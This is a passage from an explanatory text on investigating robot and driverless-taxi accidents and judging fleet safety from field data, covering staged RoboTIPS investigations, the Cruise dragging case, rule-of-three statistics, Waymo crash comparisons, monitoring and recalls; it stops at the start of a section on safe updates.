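Triggered recording takes a thirtieth of the space of continuous video and usually captures the important moments, but it misses incidents that don't set off the trigger. Hard braking is easy to detect, but a wheel rolling slowly over a foot may cause too small a jolt, and a robot that blocks a corridor for ten minutes causes none. A patient may also complain the next morning, long after the robot has overwritten its buffer.

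A hospital can reduce these failures by giving staff a button that saves the last few minutes of recordings, and by keeping a day of low-quality video. At 0.5 megabits per second, the video takes only 2.25 GB, but it means recording more people who never agreed to be recorded.

### Staged accidents

Researchers in Bristol and Oxford tested whether such records help by staging accidents and giving the evidence to investigators who had not been told what happened. In the first scenario of their project, RoboTIPS, an older woman named Rose lives alone with an assistance robot. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor while the robot, which has failed to call for help, wanders about.

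*Robot Accident Investigation* worked through a fictional investigation of this case. Rose had fallen from a chair while reaching for a high cupboard, so the robot had not caused the fall. The recorder showed that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in her flat. A cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors as well. The robot had not detected the fall, so the log had no entry for it, and a recorder triggered by falls would have saved no video.

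Winfield describes a pilot of the staged version in April 2022, with a humanoid robot called Pepper. All five volunteers were men, so Rose became Ross, and only the man playing Ross knew what would happen. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene and the robot, studied the recorder's data and interviewed Ross, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. They correctly worked out the robot's role, although the witnesses were not always reliable. According to RoboTIPS (2025), two specialists in accident investigation and robot safety also succeeded in the full run in July 2022.

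In June 2023 the researchers turned to psychological harm. In their scenario, a girl had become attached to a robot dog, which then misbehaved because of a software virus. For ethical reasons, the researchers staged only the investigation. The investigators again used witness accounts and the recorder to find the cause.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the third case, which was more difficult. Paul, a warehouse worker who wears powered arm supports to lift boxes, scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to rest and carries on without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The recorder stored 12 values a second. Six covered the electrical activity of Paul's arm muscles and the resulting commands to the motors, and the other six the position, torque and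 temperature of the two elbows.

The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power as Paul lifted the box, because every value dropped to zero. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle signals. The recorder also took readings only once a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

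Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but they also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal, because a row of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators were right about the power loss, but a broken recorder might have led them to the same conclusion. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot or replay it.

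The staged cases show that investigators can reach the right answer by combining a recorder's data with witness accounts, but not how much the recorder contributed, because no second team investigated the same case without the data. The researchers also designed both the recorder and the accidents, whereas a real accident may depend on something nobody thought to record.

### From the scene to a published finding

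*Robot Accident Investigation* divides an investigation into gathering information, analysing facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, putting remedies in place. For a hospital robot, the work might go as follows:

1. Help anyone who is hurt, then stop the robot without erasing its memory. If it keeps running, it may overwrite the accident. Block software updates, and photograph the scene before moving anything.
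2. Copy the data from the recorder, the manufacturer's servers, the remote supervisor's console and the building's cameras. Take a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, and write down who holds the originals.
3. Ask each witness separately what happened.
4. Put all the evidence on one timeline. Clocks often disagree, and an error of two seconds puts a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second 3 metres from where it really was.
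5. Work out the causes, and test the explanation on an identical robot with the same software.
6. Send recommendations to the people who can carry them out, publish the findings, and check later what changed.

The order in which investigators gather evidence can affect their conclusions. The exoskeleton investigators interviewed witnesses first and later wished they had read the data beforehand so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. A reasonable compromise is to take a first account from each witness, read the data, and then interview the witnesses again. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) had planned something similar for Rose's case in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, with written testimony collected at the scene before the investigators began.

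*Robot Accident Investigation* recommends why-because analysis for finding causes. Investigators draw a graph that links the accident to the events behind it, including things that should have happened but did not. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped, because it sent its signal through the same hub and the connection was down. When two faults are each enough to make the alarm fail, investigators could wrongly dismiss both, because repairing either one alone would not have made the alarm work.

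### The Cruise accident

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in central San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The fullest account of what Cruise did next is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

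The taxi hit the woman and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injuring her. A separate engineering study, summarised in a statement by Cruise, concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled the taxi over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

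The taxi had recorded all of this. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video, but it ended before the dragging. Police let Cruise take the taxi away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which did show the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. In the meantime, an engineer had worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath, and at 3:45 he told a channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting that more than 100 people attended.

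Later that day, Cruise briefed outsiders:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or offered | Did they learn of the dragging from Cruise? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended by the moment of impact, and a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately | No |
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | Cruise's staff did not mention it |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | The full video, which cut out; a complete copy less than three hours after the meeting | Only from the copy |
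| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | Cruise's staff did not mention it |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, with a discussion, according to Cruise's employees | Yes, on their account |
| Public Utilities Commission | An offer to show the full video, which it declined, according to Cruise's employees | No |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Some people at the briefings learned of the dragging only from the video shown there, but others already knew. Notes from Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a senior lawyer calling the taxi's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember playing the full version, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer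 could not determine which version was shown.

Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after pressure from GM.

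By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for failing to report details of the crash, according to the radio station KSFO. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a three-year agreement that also required Cruise to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise failed to do so. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following month.

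Cruise had good evidence and decided who saw it, so a better recorder would have made little difference. NHTSA learned about the dragging once it had the complete video. A regulator should therefore receive the full recording directly, within hours, along with a written account from someone who has watched it, because an official who receives nine camera views may not know where to look. Companies should also log who opens each file. More than 100 Cruise employees had entered the database that held photographs of the scene, but the company could not tell which of them had viewed the photographs.

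### Who should investigate

A manufacturer's engineers can start at once and know how the software works, so they will often find a fault fastest. But they work for the company with the most to lose from the findings. Hiring outside investigators reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it. Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, interviewed 88 people and harshly criticised the company's leaders. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report includes long quotations from Cruise's internal discussions but nothing about GM's.

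The law firm found that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because the firm called its findings provisional and concentrated on the meetings, while the charge concerned the written report. But someone who read only the company's investigation would have had a milder view of Cruise's conduct.

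Public investigators can demand evidence and have no product to defend, but their findings depend on their job. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* recounts the inquiries into a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a lorry. The highway patrol blamed the lorry driver for being across the road. NHTSA concluded that the Tesla driver was also at fault, because he could have reacted if he had been looking. Only the NTSB, whose job is to prevent the next accident, identified something for the manufacturer to fix. It found in 2017 that Autopilot's design had also contributed by letting the Tesla driver stop paying attention for so long.

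Few robots are covered by an accident investigator like the NTSB. *Robot Accident Investigation* suggests that existing health and workplace regulators should set up their own robot branches. Each investigation team would have an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. The team needs the engineer to explain the data, but the independent leader should decide what goes in the report. Sending a public team to investigate every minor injury would be too slow and expensive, so hospitals and manufacturers should investigate these themselves, as airlines do, and pass on their findings.

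### Reporting near misses in confidence

The aviation industry also learns from events in which nobody was hurt. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Airlines' safety teams usually keep what they learn away from line managers and disciplinary procedures, so that staff can speak openly.

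A remote supervisor who sent a robot the wrong way, or an engineer who noticed a fault late, might report it through a similar channel for robots. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation, which has thousands of airline pilots, because very few companies could be behind a report about, say, a hospital courier robot that opens doors with its arm. A channel would work better if it combined reports from many types of robot and published them in batches. It would still miss events that nobody noticed, so manufacturers should also search their recordings, for instance for every time a robot passed within 20 centimetres of someone at full speed.

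The main objection to confidentiality is that it could hide evidence from people who have been hurt. In European aviation, the law restricts the use of information from accident investigations in legal claims, and a robot manufacturer would welcome the same protection. A fairer arrangement would protect what employees say in confidence but leave the recorder's data available to courts. Employees might stay silent if their words could end their careers, but the recorder would collect the same data either way. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *RoAD* project has studied how recorder data from automated vehicles serves legal investigations and affects a no-blame safety culture.

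### An independent monitor for fleets

An ethical black box receives its data from the robot's own controller, so if the controller reports the wrong speed, the recorder will store that error. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, published in August 2026, proposes that a separate Independent Conformance Monitor produce the evidence. It sets out eleven requirements, each with a test that an outside party can carry out. The monitor would not be part of any control loop that has to react quickly, so the robot would still control its own braking.

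Two of the proposal's technical warnings apply to any monitor. One is that averaging many readings cannot make up for poor calibration. Suppose a distance sensor has a typical random error of 10 centimetres and also reads 3 centimetres too high. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the random error to:

10 ÷ √100 = 1 cm

The 3-centimetre error remains however many readings the monitor takes, so it can't reliably detect a smaller breach of a distance limit.

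The other warning is that a monitor can miss faults if it learns what is normal while a robot is starting up. For example, a motor might normally draw 2 amps but briefly draw 6 when it starts. If a monitor is set to raise an alarm at one and a half times the normal level and takes its reference during start-up, it will raise the alarm at 9 amps instead of 3. A fault that draws 5 amps will never trigger it, and the record will show months of successful checks. An operator can catch this by occasionally creating a harmless fault to see whether the monitor reports it.

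The proposal includes no empirical tests, so nobody knows how many real deviations such a monitor would catch or how many false ones it would report. It is still worth testing, because a second source of evidence could expose errors that a robot's own log would repeat. A trial could fit monitors to a few robots and compare the monitors' records with measurements from external cameras. But if the manufacturer also stores the monitor's data, it can withhold that data as easily as any other. A hospital that buys such a monitor should have someone else keep a copy, and the contract should let investigators read it without the manufacturer's permission.

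## Judging from field data whether a fleet is safe enough

An investigation can explain one accident, but a hospital with three courier robots or a city with a thousand driverless taxis also has to decide whether the whole fleet should keep working. That requires counting events, dividing them by the amount of work the robots did, and comparing the resulting rate with a limit.

### Choosing what to count

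Injuries matter most, but they are rare, so a small fleet can go for years without one even if it is fairly dangerous. Operators therefore need to count more frequent events as well.

| Measure | Example for a courier robot | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injuries per 100,000 hours | Too rare to reveal a change quickly |
| Near misses | Times it passes within 20 cm of someone at full speed, per 1,000 passes | The robot can't log a person it failed to detect |
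| Interventions | Times a person has to take over, per 100 hours | The figure also falls when supervisors stop paying attention |
| Rule violations | Entries into closed wards, per 1,000 trips | Many violations are harmless, and some dangerous acts break no rule |
| Time outside operating conditions | Minutes on wet floors, per 100 hours | The robot may have no sensor for the condition |

The incident rate also depends on what the number of incidents is divided by. If two robots do the same work and have the same number of incidents, but one is parked for half of its recorded hours while the other works without a break, the first will have half as many incidents per hour.

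Waymo describes how comparing crashes per mile can make driverless cars look worse than human drivers. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car, that is one crash per 100 miles. The driverless rate is twice as high, although every car in the example crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both groups makes the comparison fair.

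### Tying each measure to a claim

A count becomes useful when somebody has decided what it would disprove. In a safety case, the manufacturer argues from evidence that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, UL 4600 leaves the writer of the safety case to define what "safe" means, so the individual claims need close reading. A safety indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether one of those claims still holds. Three indicators for a courier robot might look like this:

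| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detects people before the robot gets close | Times the bumper detects a person first | One | Halve the top speed and send the recording to the manufacturer |
| The robot can stop within 1.2 metres | Distance travelled in each full stop | One stop longer than 1.2 metres | Take the robot out of service and check the brakes and floor |
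| A remote supervisor answers within 30 seconds | Share of requests that wait longer | 1% in a week | Run fewer robots until there are more staff |

An indicator that crosses its threshold shows that part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. If someone is hurt and no indicator has changed, the safety case probably lacks a claim about whatever went wrong.

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, but engineers have had little guidance on using them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published template for building them into a safety case. It also found that the basic research on continuously updated safety cases doesn't explain how to define the monitors or how to respond to a violation. A buyer whose supplier claims to track safety indicators should ask which claim each one tests and what happens when an indicator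 is violated.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot works for n hours without injuring anyone. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is:

e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if a fleet runs for n hours with no events, we can be 95% confident that the true event rate is below about 3/n per hour. If the rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

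*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations has shown only that the risk of a complication is below about 1%.

The rule assumes that somebody recorded every event and that future work will resemble past work. A thousand hours in an empty corridor reveal little about how safe a robot would be on a children's ward. The result is also an upper limit, and treating it as a best guess causes errors, especially when people combine several risks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding the limits together makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose a robot has had no collisions, falls or trapped fingers in 1,000 hours. The limit for each is 3 events per 1,000 hours, and adding them gives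 9. But the limit for all three together is still 3, because none of them happened in those 1,000 hours.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

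A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, because injuries are much more common.

A single death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, so the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

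*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like the 11 billion miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a 20% improvement, since a fleet would have dozens of deaths over that distance, but a great deal for a large improvement. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

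Waymo's driverless mileage has now reached this range, with 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week and must have passed 275 million in early July. But Kalra and Paddock's figure applies to miles without a death, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. It says it still has too few miles to detect a significant difference in that rate in the areas where it drives.

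The human rate used for comparison also changes over time, as Kalra and Paddock pointed out. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

### Testing a proposed threshold

The same arithmetic applies to schemes that give robots more freedom as they gain experience. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe one called Levels of Earned Autonomy, from their company, Wybe Labs. Permission under the scheme covers one robot, one type of task and one site. Someone who wants a robot to deliver meals in a care home under "conditional autonomy", the fourth of six levels, first has to run it under closer supervision. To move up, the robot needs:

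- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site;
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that were due to its own behaviour;
- a correct response in at least 98% of the situations it can't handle, such as withdrawing to a safe position and calling for help;
- no unresolved minor injury, near miss or anything worse.

Over 400 hours, the second condition allows one intervention. But suppose there are none:

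3 ÷ 400 hours = 0.75 per 100 hours

A perfect record therefore shows only that the rate is below 0.75, three times the permitted rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.25 takes 1,200 hours without an intervention, or four months for a robot that works ten hours a day. If there is one intervention, it takes about 1,900 hours.

The chance of having no more than one intervention in 400 hours shows how well the test separates good robots from bad ones:

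| True rate per 100 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 9% |

One in five robots with three times the permitted rate would pass, and about a quarter of robots exactly at the limit would fail. The 98% condition has a similar weakness. If in 400 hours a robot meets only 20 situations that it can't handle, a perfect record is still compatible with an underlying error rate of 14% in such situations.

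Eide and Holt call their thresholds proposals and say nobody has validated them empirically. After a robot passes, it drops a level automatically if it stops meeting the conditions, and a minor injury or near miss suspends its permission. A robot that passed its first 400 hours by luck will therefore probably be demoted or suspended later, though residents bear the risk until then. Automatic suspension also gives staff a reason not to report near misses. A care home could use the 400-hour test to extend a trial and wait for 1,200 clean hours before reducing supervision.

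The scheme is more cautious about changes of setting, so hours worked in a care home do not count towards permission to work in a private house. A robot that keeps learning on site can't rise above conditional autonomy, while one with fixed software, or with updates tested before release, can go one level higher.

None of this is much evidence about injuries. To show that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, an operator would need 300,000 hours of robot work without an injury. No single robot can work that long, but a fleet of 100, each working ten hours a day, could reach that total in 300 days.

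### Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers

The best fleet evidence concerns Waymo. The company publishes its own analysis, and in July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, released a study called *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used a different method and an earlier, smaller set of miles than Waymo's analysis.

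| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same, without Atlanta |
| Human comparison | Crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | Crashes across each whole urban area |
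| Outcome | Injuries and airbag deployments | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Result | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment | 68% fewer crashes |

Both comparisons leave out motorways and count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo has had few enough serious crashes for chance to affect the comparison with human drivers. Its percentages imply about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. For all crashes, the IIHS study found 64 involving Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is 60% to 75%.

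Some of the smaller comparisons are too uncertain to use. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes. The IIHS study also found no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo. At the human rate for those streets, about 1.1 cars would have been in a fatal crash over 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

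**Unreported crashes.** Driverless car companies have had to report even minor contacts to the federal regulator, but many human drivers never tell the police about a crash. Waymo adjusts for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach, reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They excluded 78% as too minor. They acknowledge that this is subjective, but two of the three reviewers had to agree on each case, and they counted the "maybes" against the driverless cars. Both methods found a large reduction, and because they have different weaknesses, the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

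A fleet's estimated safety benefit depends on which human drivers it is compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study puts it at 1.27. The study's area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, whereas Waymo's figure focuses on the busier streets where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's figures and 76% fewer by the study's. Waymo's method matches its own routes better but depends on more modelling.

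Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) raises a different objection, that the average human driver is a poor standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower crash rate than people does not make a fleet "safe". The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for someone asking whether replacing today's traffic with driverless cars would reduce injuries, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different one. Waymo says no public data would let it compare itself with taxi drivers. It can compare its cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

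**Roads and passengers.** According to Quartz (2026), analysts have objected that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results therefore don't extend to country roads, and the cities in the analysis have little snow. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the study's 64 crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much.

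**Control of the data.** Teoh and colleagues work for IIHS, not Waymo, but they relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that companies had written and often partly redacted. Two of the three had also worked with some of Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such studies. The checklist is sensible, but the study is less independent than a city's own measurements would be. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could count Cruise's crashes but not calculate a crash rate. They want the government to require companies to report their mileage in each place every month, and they say that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

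Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of city street. The evidence doesn't cover other companies' cars, and it isn't yet enough to show whether Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths per mile.

### A good average with a bad fault inside it

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, encounters 500 flooded roads and drives into 25 of them. If one of those 25 cars injures someone, the fleet's injury rate rises by 0.1 per million miles, which would take Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77, still far below the human rate of 3.77. But a car that drives into one flooded road in 20 has a serious fault, and every car with the same software has it.

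Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists flooded streets, closed roads, school buses and emergency scenes among the situations that driverless taxis have handled badly, some of which led Waymo to issue recalls. To find such faults, a company has to measure failures per encounter instead of per mile. The rule of three still applies, so a company that wants to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000 needs 3,000 encounters without a violation.

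Breaking an average down by type of crash also helps. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the car in front. Other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, but the confidence interval ranges from 65% less often to 3% more often.

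Sudden braking may be part of the reason. A car that brakes for a harmless object makes a rear-end collision more likely, even if the driver behind is legally at fault. Engadget cites a report that sudden stops gave Waymo and Zoox test drivers sprains and whiplash. Waymo's comparison would not include such injuries, because it covers only miles without a human driver and only crashes in which something touched the car.

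### Drift and software updates

Drift is a gradual change that makes earlier evidence less relevant. A robot's brakes may wear, a hospital may lay shinier floors, or visitors may become less careful around a robot they have seen many times.

Slow drift is hard to detect even in frequent events. Suppose a hospital's robots normally brake hard 40 times a month. By chance alone, the count will often fall between about 30 and 50. If drift doubles the true rate, one month's count will probably show it. If drift raises the rate by 10%, the hospital would need about 16 months of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Injuries are rarer, so detecting a similar rise in them might take decades. Operators therefore need indicators based on common events. Pooling data from a whole fleet can also help them detect drift that no single hospital could see,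 but not if the drift comes from a change at only one hospital, such as new floors.

An update can make field records out of date overnight, just as it does with earlier tests. Waymo's analysis combines all its software versions, and a large total can hide a new problem. Imagine that old versions of some software had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and that the latest version has had 1.8 over 10 million:

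(120 + 18) ÷ 210 = 0.66 per million miles

The latest version is three times as dangerous, but the combined rate has risen by only a tenth.

Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few for statistical tests. It uses the public analysis to check its past decisions, and relies on its safety case and separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready. The concern about too few miles is reasonable for deaths. A version that ran on every car for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles, and zero deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than ten times the national human rate in 2013. The same six weeks would be informative for injury crashes, because human drivers would have about 90 over that distance and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 16. The company could therefore publish injury results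 for each major version, or at least for each quarter.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. A new voice for the door announcements doesn't affect the evidence about braking, but a new vision model undermines most of it. The manufacturer can list which claims in the safety case the update could affect, repeat the tests for those claims, and reset their indicators to zero. Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing faults.

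### What NIST found about monitoring

In March 2026 NIST published a broader survey of monitoring under the number AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three NIST workshops and 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories. They wrote mainly about generative AI, so the robot examples here are additions:

| Category | What it checks | Example for a courier robot |
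|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Missed detections of people |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Lost connections, flat batteries |
| Human factors | Do people understand it, and is its work of good quality? | Staff who can't tell where it is about to go |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Commands from an unknown device |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Missing logs of safety software |
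| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Porters' jobs, patients' use of corridors |

None of the six is specifically about physical injury, which a robot operator would need to add.

Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues report also apply to robots. Participants asked how to set a baseline and how far performance may depart from it before somebody acts. A hospital can use the rate at which its porters bump into people as a baseline for its robots, just as it can use their rate of late deliveries.

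Field data also lacks reliable "ground truth", a record of what really happened to compare with the system's own account. A robot's log omits the people it fails to detect, so the hospital could ask someone to watch video of 300 randomly chosen encounters. If the robot detected the person in all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1% of people.

Logs are often scattered across different systems. For a hospital courier robot, these might include the lifts, the remote supervisor's console and the hospital's accident book. Organisations lack an established way to share incidents. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. For example, a supervisor under pressure to keep the intervention rate low can wait longer before taking over.

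The survey covers what experts and published papers describe as difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. It still gives robot buyers a useful list of questions.

### Robots without published records

The data on driverless taxis are flawed, but they are far better than the data on most delivery and service robots. Legally required crash reports, published mileage, and police records of human crashes made the Waymo comparisons possible. All three are usually missing for courier robots in hospitals.

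Diligent reports 1.25 million Moxi deliveries without a count of injuries, contacts or interventions. If the company could show that the robots had injured nobody, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 injuries per million deliveries. But the absence of published injuries doesn't show that none occurred. Even with an injury count, a hospital would struggle to find a comparable figure for human porters.

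A hospital can't fill this gap from its own experience. Three robots working ten hours a day complete about 11,000 hours in a year. A year without an injury would rule out only rates above 27 injuries per 100,000 hours, which for those three robots is about one injury every four months. The manufacturer has data from every site. With 100 robots also working ten hours a day, a year without an injury would rule out rates above 0.8 per 100,000 hours.

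The monthly near-miss reports that a hospital can require in its purchase contract should therefore cover the whole fleet, broken down by software version and type of site. They should also give hours worked, deliveries, contacts with people, injuries and interventions. Companies may object that competitors could use the figures, but a manufacturer can combine figures from hospitals of the same type without naming them. A hospital that lacks these figures can't check a supplier's claim that its robots have an excellent safety record.

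## Correcting, restricting and retiring robots

The table lists, from mildest to most severe, the possible responses when field data shows a problem with a fleet.

| Response | Who can order it | When it makes sense | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Manufacturer, operator or regulator | People can avoid the hazard once they know about it | Bystanders never see the warning |
| Narrower operating conditions | Manufacturer or operator; a regulator that issues permits | The failure depends on a place, time, speed or type of weather | Nobody recognises the condition in time |
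| Software update | Manufacturer; some regulators can demand a correction | Engineers know the cause, and it is in the software | The update introduces a new fault |
| Suspension | Operator, manufacturer or permit authority | The harm is severe, or nobody can explain it yet | People who rely on the robots have no substitute |
| Recall | Manufacturer, or a regulator with recall powers | Every robot of one model has the same defect | The remedy doesn't work, or doesn't reach robots that have changed hands |
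| Withdrawal | Operator or manufacturer; market surveillance authorities in the EU | No correction makes the risk acceptable | The operator no longer has enough staff to do the work |

A recall can be milder than a suspension. In the United States, a manufacturer can recall a car by declaring a defect and sending an update while the car stays in use. In EU law, a recall means getting products back from their users, and a withdrawal means stopping the supply of products that haven't reached users yet. A hospital should check which meaning its contract uses.

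The choice depends partly on what will happen before a correction takes effect. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, about 1.5 times a week. The company decided on a software fix on 30 October and finished installing it 18 days later. If the old rate continued until then, the expected number of further violations was:

1.5 × 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 4

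A restriction can start the same day, before anyone knows the cause. For a serious hazard, the safest order is therefore to restrict the robots first, then find the cause, install the update, and lift the restriction once there is evidence that the update works. Companies have a reason to skip the restriction, because it loses them business.

### Making an update safely

Suppose a hospital's courier robots keep bumping into a new glass door. The manufacturer could correct them as follows:

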